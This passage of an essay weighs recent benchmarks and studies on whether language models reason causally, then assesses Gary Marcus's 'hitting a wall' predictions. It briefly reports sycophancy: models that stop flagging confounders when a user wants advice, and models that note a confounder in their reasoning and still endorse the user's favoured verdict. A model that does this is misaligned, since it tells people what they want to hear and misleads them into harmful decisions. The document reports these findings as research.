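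They then removed information from the questions. Without the causal graph and the background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, although a formal solution needs the graph. Without some or all of the probabilities, accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above that. GPT-5.2 always answered one question about hard-working people correctly, but almost always got it wrong when the word "hard" was deleted. It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time, even before any words were deleted.

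Another test, CounterBench, has similar counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every commercial model tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about what random guessing would score.

Some of these results are strong evidence against causal reasoning in language models, but several of the steps from them to "no causal reasoning" are weaker than they seem.

### When comparing two numbers is correct

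Many CLadder questions about the average effect of a treatment give one probability without the treatment and one with it. A model can answer by comparing them and checking whether the question is about an increase or a decrease. Clarke and colleagues count this as a shortcut, but comparing the two probabilities is the right method at the second hospital, where half the doctors always prescribe the drug and the other half never do. Nothing there influences both the prescription and recovery, so the recovery rates in the records, 50% and 70%, are also the rates we would see if everyone or no one got the drug.

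*Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general test for when comparing conditional probabilities is valid. If no open path connects the treatment to the outcome after every arrow leaving the treatment is deleted, P(y|do(x)) equals P(y|x), and the comparison is valid. At the second hospital, deleting the arrow from drug to recovery leaves no open path between them. At the first, the path through severity remains, so the comparison fails.

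Dai and colleagues call a question "causally naive" if a calculation from a lower rung of the ladder can answer it. When they generated questions from random graphs without filtering, 57.9% of those about interventions and counterfactuals were naive. A model that answers these questions by comparing two numbers has not made a mistake, and it may have checked the graph first and found nothing to correct for.

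The criticism is stronger for questions with more numbers. Some CLadder questions give as many as seven probabilities, and comparing the first two still predicts the answer. In the hospital question, the first two recovery rates, 80% and 90% for mild patients, give the right answer only because the drug also helps severe patients. If it instead cut recovery among severe patients from 40% to 10%, the average effect would be half of +10 plus half of −30, a loss of ten points, but the first two rates would still be 80% and 90%. The random forest gets 97% of these treatment questions right, so CLadder can't contain many cases like that. CLadder therefore can't distinguish a model that does the whole calculation from one that compares only the first two numbers.

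The small drop without the graph is less damning, because it shows that the graph was mostly redundant. When a question lists recovery rates by severity and the share of severe cases, it is more or less obvious that the solver should weight the rates by those shares. Everyday names also help, since most people would guess that sicker patients get more treatment. A test of whether a model uses the graph when it matters would keep the numbers and change the arrows. If the third variable were blood pressure a week after treatment, for example, it would be an effect of the drug, and averaging over the whole hospital's mix would give the wrong answer.

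Models can legitimately score above 50% even when the probabilities are missing. A model asked whether smoking raises the risk of cancer, with no figures given, should say yes. Some questions don't depend on probabilities, including deterministic counterfactuals (stories like the firing squad, where the rules have no exceptions), questions about which method to use, and questions about collider bias, the false correlation that appears when one looks only at cases with a shared effect. These three types make up 1,466 of the 9,866 questions. A model that got all of them right and guessed the rest would score 57%, so if the reported averages include them, they could account for up to seven of the points above 50%. The remainder probably comes from a mix of general knowledge and patterns in the generated questions. The result does show that models fall back on recited facts when they lack better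 information.

The "hard-working" example shows real brittleness. But the study labels those runs "GPT-5.2", the name it uses elsewhere for the model without reasoning. The model got 75% of this type of question right without reasoning and 99% with it, and a score of 99% leaves little room for large swings between near-identical questions.

The breakdown by type of question is the most informative part of the study:

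| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 87% | 81% | 95% |
| Average effect of a treatment | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| Natural direct effect | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 49% | 70% | 94% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 57% | 95% |

(A natural direct effect is the part of a cause's influence that doesn't pass through some intermediate variable.)

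On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest does no better than chance, but the three models run with reasoning scored between 89% and 94%. The features used by the random forest therefore don't explain how those models answer correctly.

The results on collider bias questions count against the theory that the models absorbed CLadder's patterns in training. Because of a quirk in the generator, the answers to these questions depend only on whether the question is phrased with a "not". This is the easiest pattern in the test, and the random forest gets all of these questions right. A model that had learned to exploit CLadder should have learned this pattern first, yet GPT-5.2 got only 59% of the questions right with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 70%.

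### The CounterBench puzzle

The low CounterBench scores still need explaining. The reasoning setting doesn't explain them, because GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52.1% with reasoning on. Clarke and colleagues take the scores as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to other tests.

The researchers' own comparison is evidence against their explanation for the high CLadder scores. The small models they trained on CLadder scored between 59% and 72% on CounterBench, and the random forest scored 79%. The habits learned from CLadder therefore carry over at least in part, so a commercial model that had learned them should have scored above chance, but none did. The researchers acknowledge that the commercial models don't seem to rely on the same features as the random forest, but that also weakens their explanation.

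The 79% score is also hard to interpret. The researchers write that the random forest "transfers" to CounterBench, which implies that it was trained only on CLadder. But it was at chance on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals, so it would be odd for it to do so much better on CounterBench's. If it was also trained on some of CounterBench, the score would show only that CounterBench has surface patterns of its own. Either way, a classifier can predict most of the answers without reasoning, which reveals little about why the language models can't.

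Models from 3 billion weights up to GPT-5.6 Sol all score within two or three points of 50%, so the test itself may be at fault. Clarke and colleagues used what they call a one-word prompt, presumably one that demands a yes or no, and Dai and colleagues list CounterBench among the data sets with ambiguously worded questions. The scores would follow this pattern if the answer key were based on a different reading of the questions from the models'. A complete inability to reason about counterfactuals would also produce it, but wouldn't explain the 94% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactual questions. Someone should read a few hundred of the written-out answers to check which explanation fits.

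### Taking away the names

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tests for recitation more directly by replacing the names in CLadder questions with X1, X2 and so on, while keeping the graph, the numbers and the correct answer the same. This change wouldn't affect the answers of a system that worked from the graph and the numbers.

Replacing real names with placeholders lowered the models' accuracy, but only on some questions. For five small models, average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 54.2% on intervention questions and by 2.7 points on counterfactuals, but didn't fall on association. Nine larger models, some of them from 2025 and 2026, lost an average of 6.7 points on interventions. The losses were biggest on topics where people have strong beliefs about causes, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points). On questions whose names were already nonsense, swapping in new placeholders made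 almost no difference, which rules out the placeholders themselves as the problem.

This is good evidence that the models relied on their training text about vaccines and smoking when they had to answer immediately. Yu and Zhou scored each model on the probability of "yes" or "no" as its first word, so the models couldn't write out a calculation first. Most people couldn't do the hospital sum in their head within a second either, and would fall back on what they knew about drugs. Yu and Zhou also tried prompts with explicit steps, which narrowed the gap, but mainly by making the smaller models worse on the original questions.

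*Caliper* also reports much larger losses, of 30 and 18 points, on two tests of everyday causal reasoning. These losses are less informative because the researchers replaced every noun in those tests, which removed the information needed to answer. The easy question "What if he had dropped a feather on his foot instead of a hammer?" becomes "What if he had dropped X1 on X2 instead of X3?", which neither a model nor a person could answer.

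The best figures for a model that does write out its reasoning come from Clarke and colleagues, who ran GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning on CLadder's published question sets. It scored 94.2% on the set designed to be easy, 94.1% on the set with nonsense words, and 95.2% on a set in which the causal relationships contradict common sense. A model that recited facts would have none to recite for the nonsense set, and its facts would often mislead it on the last one. GPT-5.5 may be using tricks with numbers on some of these questions, but it can't be recalling the answers from memorized facts about the world.

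In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried another way to keep models from answering from memory. They collected passages that describe one event causing another, then showed three leading models each pair of events without the passage. They kept only the pairs that all three models agreed had no inherent causal link, which left 4,145 passages. Each passage comes with three five-option questions, about what caused what, what a new action would do, and what would have happened otherwise. One passage describes a heart patient whose blocked artery went untreated for four hours. A reader has to infer that opening the artery would restore the blood flow, and that earlier detection would have reduced the damage.

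GPT-5 correctly answered 93% of the questions about stated causes, 82% of those about interventions and 72% of those about counterfactuals. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well. Guessing would get 20%, so the models were clearly using passages whose causal links they didn't already know. Their scores fell at each level, as the ladder of causation would suggest. Li and colleagues attribute many of the errors on the higher levels to answers that strayed from the passage. The questions on those levels may also be harder or vaguer. Another language model drafted the hypothetical situations and their answers, which people then edited, whereas the stated causes came directly from the annotated passages.

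Open questions are harder still to mark. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected 220 of them, of the type "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" GPT-5.5 came first of six models with 64.6 out of 100. The score is the average of two marks, one for whether the answer really contains the causal links that it appears to and one for how well it meets a checklist written for the question. Since there is no answer key, 64.6 doesn't mean that a third of the answers were wrong. The recurring faults are familiar from human essays, such as skipped steps and drifting back to the world as it is. (GPT-5.4, from the same company as the winner, did the marking.)

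### Knowing better and not mentioning it

All of these tests present the problem to the model as a causal one, unlike a manager who pastes in some sales figures. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each with a correlation that didn't justify a causal conclusion, for example because there was no control group. Okumura presented the scenarios to four leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, either as material for academic scrutiny or as the basis for practical advice.

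The models pointed out the problem in 92% to 100% of cases in the academic version, but in 7% to 18% in the practical version. When the user wanted concrete recommendations or a rationale for them, only one answer in 200 pointed it out. After Okumura added one follow-up, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships", the models again pointed out the problem in 71% to 100% of cases.

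The follow-up nearly tells the models what the user wants to hear, so their recovery shows only that they have the relevant knowledge. The failure is still serious. A hospital manager who asked for a plan, reporting that 50% of patients recovered with the drug and 70% without it, would probably get a well-written plan to ban a drug that works. This is the most parrot-like behavior in the recent literature, because the models' caution seems to depend on whether the request sounds academic. But they do have the causal knowledge and fail to apply it unless the conversation calls for it.

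Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, found a similar gap within single answers. A model would sometimes correctly note in its reasoning that the severity of patients' illness confounded a claim, then judge the claim valid. This was especially common when the user had pushed for that verdict. Other models were too cautious. On a set of counterfactual cases, GPT-5.2 answered "it depends" 92% of the time and did worse than the much older GPT-4 Turbo. Chang then added a checker that had no access to the correct answers and only rejected verdicts that didn't follow from the model's own reasoning. This reduced the hedging and improved the results, but it didn't help GPT-3.5, which couldn't produce a coherent analysis.

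Some low scores on causal tests therefore reflect how a model reports its conclusions rather than what it can work out. If models only repeated causal statements, we would expect the opposite failure, in which a model gives a confident, fluent answer with no analysis behind it.

### Lessons from invented systems

If models could only repeat causal statements, practice on imaginary systems should teach them very little about anything else. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) tested this in *CauSim*. They had language models write small causal systems as computer programs, with up to ten variables named by meaningless four-letter strings. Each program works as a simulator, so overriding a variable and running the program gives the true result of an intervention. For a counterfactual, one first searches for the hidden conditions that fit what happened, then overrides the variable and runs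 the program again.

A model with 3 billion weights, small by current standards, attempted thousands of questions about these systems. The researchers checked its answers against the simulators and trained it further on the correct ones. Its accuracy on nonsense systems it had never seen rose from 14.7% to 39.2%, compared with 44.7% for GPT-5.5 on the same questions. An answer counts only if the model gets every variable in the system right, so these scores are lower than they would be on a yes-or-no test. On systems with medical names, which it had not trained on, the small model improved from 18.3% to 31.1%. It also improved on problems written in English and on some that other researchers had built.

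Reciting facts can't explain why practicing on nonsense helped the model with medicine. A somewhat larger model improved about as much from practicing on systems it had written itself as from systems GPT-5 had written.

GPT-5.5's scores are also weak evidence for the claim. It scored 60.9% on the medical systems and 44.7% on the nonsense ones. Familiar names may have helped it, as they helped the models in *Caliper*. But the medical systems may just have been easier, since the nonsense ones were not the same systems with the names changed.

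Dai and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale, with 66,603 training questions in symbols, code and English. They limited the share of questions that a model could get right just by comparing two conditional probabilities. The training raised the score of a model with 4 billion weights from 24% to 51% on new questions of the same types, most of which ask for a calculated probability instead of a yes or no. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, without this training, got 46% on a sample of them. On seven outside tests, including CLadder and Corr2Cause, models trained this way beat models trained on two rival data sets by an average of 8 points.

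These experiments also bear on whether engineers have to build causal machinery into a network by hand. The trained networks are ordinary language models with additional training and have no such machinery. However, people designed the training procedure, and its graders are structural causal models of the kind Pearl recommends. Pearl could reasonably claim some credit for the theory behind the training, though not for the design of the networks.

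### Scoring the parrot theory

The performance claim was wrong. *Causal Parrots* implied that language models would fail on questions whose answers nobody had written down. A reasoning model now gets about 94% of CLadder's questions right when the variables are nonsense words, and about as many when the facts contradict common sense. Some of that accuracy may come from numerical shortcuts, but none of it can come from reciting facts about the world. The deterministic counterfactuals, on which the random forest fails, make it unlikely that shortcuts explain all of it.

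Pearl predicted in 2023 that ChatGPT "won't generalize" from the firing squad to another story with the same structure. That prediction also failed, at least as a forecast about language models in general, because models no longer need coaching to reason about short, fully specified stories. The CounterBench scores are the best evidence against this conclusion, which should change if the benchmark's prompt and answer key turn out to be sound.

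The evidence supports a narrower claim, that models rely on familiar associations when they have to answer immediately. Under that condition, removing the names lowers their scores by several points. Models also make many more mistakes on larger systems, and they often fail to mention confounders when a user just wants advice. The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.6 Sol, so the scores don't show the limit of what AI systems can do at the end of 2026.

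Right answers on a public test can't establish how a model reached them, so it is not settled whether the models are "causal" in the sense that *Causal Parrots* denies. Clarke and colleagues sensibly recommend keeping the question generator secret and always reporting how well a simple program does on the same questions. A secret test that paired the same numbers with different causal graphs, and included questions about drugs that help one group while harming another, would do much more to settle this than another high score on CLadder.

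## Gary Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall

Pearl doubted deep learning because he saw limits on what it could learn about causes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who gave the prediction of a wall its best-known wording, started instead from the view that neural networks could fill in the gaps between their training examples but could not go far beyond them.

Marcus's evidence was a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, giving 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the training included no example where the last digit should be 1. A person who has grasped the rule "repeat what you get" could copy odd numbers without seeing an example first.

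Most of Marcus's later criticism grew out of this result. Causation was a small part of it.

### Ten limits

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, lists ten limits of the method. In his order, deep learning:

1. needs a great deal of data
2. transfers poorly to changed situations
3. has no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause inside a sentence
4. struggles with inferences that go beyond what a text states
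5. is opaque
6. makes little use of what people already know
7. cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation
8. presumes a largely stable world
9. gives answers that people can't fully trust
10. is difficult to engineer with

Marcus gives the seventh a single paragraph. His example is that taller children know more words, because children grow and learn words at the same time. He writes that a network can easily learn this correlation but has no inherent representation of where it comes from. He cites Pearl and remarks that few deep learning researchers had worked on the problem, but he offers no theorem or experiment. His main reason for saying the field needs different methods is the one from 1997, that networks don't generalize outside their training examples.

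All ten headings except the eighth contain the words "thus far". They describe the systems of early 2018, mostly accurately, so later systems can't refute them. Marcus makes his forecasts elsewhere in the paper, where he says that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and that other techniques must supplement it if the field is to reach general intelligence.

Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols, as algebra and ordinary software do. The equation f = ma works even for numbers nobody has tried, and the 1997 networks couldn't generalize in this way. A hybrid system would use neural networks for perception and symbols for inference and abstraction.

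One of the ten limits Marcus described was that deep learning lacked any mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. As an example, he defines a "schmister" as a sister over 10 and under 21, and points out that anyone who hears the definition can say at once whether they have one. Reasoning models no longer have this limit. They now get about 94% of CLadder's causal questions right when the variables have nonsense names, which a model can make sense of only from the question itself.

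### From "thus far" to "hitting a wall"

Marcus dropped the hedge, at least from the title, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in the magazine Nautilus on March 10, 2022. He made two main arguments, one about scale and one about symbols.

Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that language models improve steadily as they get more data and computing power. Marcus replied that such "scaling laws" are observed trends that may not last, and that they measure word prediction rather than comprehension. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", which is much more cautious than his article's title.

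Marcus argued that much human knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, that neural networks struggled even with arithmetic, and that symbolic programs are better at exact calculation and easier to verify formally. He also thought a hybrid of the two would be less opaque than a neural network alone.

The essay doesn't argue from causation. Marcus made his clearest causal forecast three months later, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, where he offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Marcus predicted that if GPT-4 was basically a larger GPT-3, it would still lack "a genuine causal model of the world", and he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would need only a day with it to find many failures of causal, physical and temporal reasoning.

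The first half of Marcus's forecast was right about causal reasoning. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and answered 62% of CLadder's questions correctly that year, not much better than guessing. But the forecast was only about GPT-4, whose successors do far better on the same kind of question. He didn't say how to test the second half, so it is not settled.

### Cranberry and grape juice

Marcus and Davis had been collecting deep learning failures for some time. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the beginnings of short stories to continue. In the most famous one, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay, you have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

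The table shows all six examples in the article, with the continuations that Alexander got from a newer version of GPT-3 two years later and reported in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*.

| Story | GPT-3 in 2020 | Newer GPT-3 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in the cranberry juice | You die | You take a sip to see if it ruins the taste |
| A table is too wide for the doorway | Saw the door in half and remove the top half | Take the legs off the table |
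| A lawyer's suit is stained, but his bathing suit is clean | He wears the bathing suit to court | He wears it, with an excuse ready |
| Where are the clothes I left at the dry cleaner's? | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's |
| Penny warns Janet that Jack already has a top | "He will get a top" | "He will like a bottom" |
| Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette | The story turns to the founding of a cremation association | The ash makes the lemonade more bitter |

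Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3's "causal understanding is shaky", among several other complaints. They explained the juice story by saying that, in GPT-3's training text, phrases about not smelling anything and then drinking often come before a death. They also found that GPT-3 correctly picked "safe" when they presented the juice question as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They argued that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to trust GPT-3, but weaker evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

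Alexander scored the newer version at 4.5 out of 6. He saw a pattern in which Marcus shows that a model fails at something trivial, a bigger model soon succeeds, and critics then move on to slightly harder examples.

Davis and Marcus (2022) responded with a larger rerun in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. The six published stories came from a set of 157 tests, of which GPT-3 had passed 45% in 2020. The newer version passed 50% of the 80 tests they reran, but some answers had become worse. One test asked how many frogs are on a log that starts with six after two leave and three join. GPT-3's answer was seven in 2020, which is correct, and five in 2022. Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline.

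They were right, and the arithmetic makes the point stronger. If a model's answers were coin flips, a rerun of six failures would produce at least four successes about a third of the time, without any improvement in the model. (Their own grading was strict, though. The newer version's verdict on the juice, that it wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine, counted as "flawed".)

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's article, the six above and nine that the earlier GPT-2 had failed. If each answer had even odds of being right, chance would produce that result once in 32,768 tries. Contamination of the training data could explain it, because the prompts were famous by then and Marcus and Davis had published the right answers beside the wrong ones. One commenter reworded a couple of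 the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is weak evidence against contamination. A current model's answers to all 80 examples, with the details changed, would be much better evidence.

Marcus replied that each example was a sample from a general weakness, so fixing one did not remove the weakness. This is a reasonable position, but it implies that equally simple failures should remain easy to find in every new model. The LessWrong post proposes a good test, which is to find a set of prompts that make GPT-4 look foolish and mostly still work on GPT-5. Marcus argued similarly about image generators. When Alexander declared that he had won a bet with a reader over what they would be able to draw, Marcus granted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won on the specifics, but disputed that the underlying problem of building wholes correctly out of parts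 was solved.

### NetHack

The most concrete evidence in the Nautilus essay was a competition at the end of 2021 to play NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by about 3 to 1. NetHack is a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a dungeon drawn in text characters, collects items and fights monsters in search of an amulet. Marcus suggested that the symbolic program won because the game generates a new dungeon every time, so a player can't rely on memorized moves and has to reason about what the objects are and how they relate. He wrote that neural networks "frequently stumble when confronted with novelty".

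This held up well for years. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, a benchmark page from the time of the first reasoning models, scores progress from 0% at the start of the game to 100% for winning. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%, and GPT-4o averaged 0.37%. The best single run by any model reached the third level of the dungeon. The models couldn't play NetHack even though their training data no doubt included a great deal about it.

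*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game on a public server on September 21, 2026. The win came on the model's third attempt and took 37,140 turns. Kenny believes it is the first recorded win by a language model agent. Astra played through a harness, a program that shows a model the state of the game and carries out its commands. In January, Kenny had thought that a person would need to craft this harness with great care, but Astra wrote all of it, including helper programs for tedious tasks and files for notes.

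The conditions differed from those of the 2021 contest. Astra could consult reference material, including the game's source code, and it played a dwarven Valkyrie, which players consider one of the easiest characters. It also won only one of three attempts, which isn't mastery. But Marcus had used NetHack to argue that networks can't cope with freshly generated situations, and Astra coped with them for 37,140 turns. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar jump in another game that changes with every run. Models that could barely win a few months earlier now win more than 90% of games on the easiest setting, though at most 20% on the hardest.

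In 2018, Marcus proposed general game playing as one of four challenges for the field, and he required that a system carry over what it learned in one game to the next. None of these results measures that transfer, but they come from general-purpose models, which are closer to what he asked for than a separate network for each game.

### Progress after March 2022

An ordinary reader in 2022 would have taken the title "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" to mean that progress would stop or slow sharply. That looked plausible for a while. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release, and no model since has led it for much more than three months. The length of a lead depends on competition as well as progress, but 2023 was the closest the record comes to a plateau.

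Marcus published his first scorecard, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, in March 2024, exactly two years after the essay. He went through the essay claim by claim and marked most of it "still true". He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but said that the essay had been about obstacles to general intelligence. He wanted only to use newer examples and soften the title slightly. Some of the claims he scored couldn't have been proved wrong. In the essay, he had answered "Maybe, but maybe not" to the suggestion that computers would soon think, read legal documents and give medical advice, and he marked this as pending or still true.

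In early 2025 he published a second scorecard, *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, arguing that recent events had vindicated the essay. His main claim was now that "pure scaling" of language models, meaning more data and computing power for the same design, would not produce general intelligence. He noted that prominent people in the industry now agreed, and that companies had turned to a new method of letting models reason for longer before answering. He conceded that he hadn't anticipated in the essay how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports from web searches, might work.

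Neither scorecard has an entry on causation.

Marcus didn't invent the claim about pure scaling afterward, since it appears in his 2022 essay. But it concerns only one way of doing deep learning. Reasoning models are still neural networks, so their success is a success for deep learning, whatever it implies about scaling.

Two measures show how much AI has improved. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports a score of 41.3%. In mathematics, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of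 AI results, which was more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

As a forecast about general progress, the title failed.

The Remote Labor Index covers only work that a freelancer can do at a computer, and even the best model falls short of the professional on most projects. The count of open problems ranks the problems by how often papers mention them and doesn't measure what anyone learned from the solutions. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Neither measure isolates causal reasoning, since a freelancer can design a good logo without it and a proof in number theory involves no interventions.

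Marcus raised related objections after the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that the proof is 250,000 pages long. He compares it to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which was impressive but didn't generalize to much else.

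Marcus's comparison of Claude to Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model. His better argument is that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check every step of a proof, so success there may not spread to fields such as business or biology. But if progress depended entirely on such checking, scores on freelance projects, which no proof checker can approve, should have stayed low. The best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months.

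His complaint about reliability, the ninth of the ten limits he listed in 2018, has held up much better. In late 2026 he still says that AI isn't trustworthy enough for many uses, and the evidence so far mostly supports him. The best agent fails more than half of its freelance projects, and leading models seldom warn a manager about a confounder unless the request sounds academic. The narrower claim that models are now far more capable than they are dependable still holds.

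### Whether tools make a hybrid

Marcus replies that the recent successes came from hybrid systems. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, a conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, he says that most progress of the last couple of years came from things outside the language model, such as loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. He says people call this the harness, "but that harness is really symbolic AI".

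Some results do fit this description. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four agents into a newly generated Minecraft world and told them to defeat the game's final dragon. The agents controlled their players entirely through code, using a library that people had written. They succeeded after 27 hours and 605 deaths, having written 2,783 programs. The Riemann proof relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on mathlib, its library of over two million lines of mathematics. Hundreds or thousands of people wrote that library, which makes the proof the best case for Marcus. He was right when he wrote in 2022 that symbols lend themselves to formal verification.

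A proof checker such as Lean can help a model discover a proof by guiding the search step by step, but if it is used only on the finished proof, it just adds certainty that the proof is correct. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company hadn't disclosed which way it had used the checker. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much Lean contributed to the results.

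GPT-4 answered the juice question and the other 14 prompts without such tools, in at most 50 words each. Marcus has also counted the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as partly symbolic, because its training used fixed rules to check some of the answers. But those rules shape the network during training and aren't part of the finished model.

There are also hybrids of the kind Marcus first had in mind, in which people design the symbolic part. AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, was one. A more recent hybrid includes AlexNot, a program without a neural network that Case and Danger built for ARC-AGI-2, a test made of unfamiliar puzzles (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026). On its own, AlexNot solved 13% of the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural network that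 had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard, better than either alone. This is evidence that symbols can add something, especially when computing power is scarce.

Marcus said in 2018 that deep learning must be supplemented, and in 2022 that with hybrids "maybe we finally have a chance", but he never said that adding symbols would be enough. The success of models with tools is therefore compatible with his view, but he didn't forecast it precisely, since he set no date and didn't specify what kind of hybrid was needed. His definition of a symbol is also very broad. The 2022 essay suggests that embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words, look remarkably like symbols. If embeddings count, every language model was a hybrid from the start, and no result could count as evidence against his claim.

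Marcus's claim held if it means that networks do better with access to calculators, interpreters and proof checkers, and he deserves credit for defending such tools when the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was calling further investment in symbolic methods "a huge mistake". But if he meant that engineers must build symbolic machinery into the system for each kind of task, the claim failed in NetHack, where the model wrote its own. Writing programs also poses a problem for the argument from 1997. An interpreter executes the code, but whoever writes it has to decide what the variables stand for and what should happen to values nobody has tried yet, and in Minecraft a neural network wrote the code 2,783 times.

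None of this supports the causal version of the prediction, because a Python interpreter has no causal model. From the hospital's records of severe and mild cases, it can calculate either the raw recovery rates, which make the drug look harmful, or the rates adjusted for severity, which show that it helps. Both calculations are correct, and the interpreter runs whichever one the network writes, so the network has to do the causal reasoning needed to choose the adjusted rates.

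## The claim that machines need causal models to learn as people do

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, four cognitive scientists argued that causal reasoning is central to how people learn (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016). They held that people learn quickly because they build models of whatever produces the things they see. The neural networks of the time learned patterns that predicted an answer, and they needed far more examples than people did. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper in 2017 with replies from other researchers.

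Pearl's argument was about which questions can be answered with a given kind of data, and Marcus's was about how far a network can generalize beyond its training examples. Lake and colleagues asked how much experience a learner needs, which is easier to measure. They set two challenges, one with handwritten characters and one with a video game, and gave human results for both.

### What a beginner already knows

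In this paper, a causal model describes the process that produces an observation. The process is a series of pen strokes for a written letter, and the rules by which each move changes the screen for a game. A player who knows those rules can answer questions about interventions, such as what will happen if they jump.

Lake and colleagues argued that people build causal models quickly because they build on what they already know. By about two months of age, infants expect objects to persist and not to pass through one another, which they call intuitive physics. Infants also expect people to have goals and to pursue them efficiently, which they call intuitive psychology. This lets someone who watches an expert avoid the birds in a game conclude that birds are dangerous without dying in the game first. People also reuse familiar parts when they learn new concepts. An adult who sees one picture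 of a strange two-wheeled vehicle recognizes the wheels and handlebars, and can then sketch other vehicles of the same kind.

In the paper, Lake and colleagues called themselves "agnostic" about whether these abilities are innate or learned. They expected that future neural networks might have them, either because engineers built them in or because the networks learned them from related tasks.

They were more doubtful that data and computing power alone would be enough. They reasoned that evolution produced the brain by varying its structure, while training only adjusts the weights of a structure that engineers have already chosen. Learning these abilities from scratch by adjusting weights, they wrote, "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available".

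### Drawing a letter after seeing it once

In 2015, Lake and two co-authors released Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with five tasks that a single system is meant to perform. In the best-known task, the learner sees one example of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 from the same alphabet. The other four are splitting a character into strokes, drawing new examples of it, inventing characters that would fit a given alphabet, and inventing characters freely.

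Their own system, Bayesian Program Learning, treats each character as a small program for moving a pen. The program chains simple movements from a library into strokes and specifies how the strokes connect. Given an image, the system searches for strokes that could plausibly have produced it. Running the program again with some random variation produces another handwritten version of the same character. The system first learns from 964 characters in 30 other alphabets, including recordings of people drawing them.

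Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, report that this system chose the wrong character 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people (who answered quickly and had no incentive to be careful) and 13.5% for a simple neural network. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Judges who tried to tell the system's new examples from human ones were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance.

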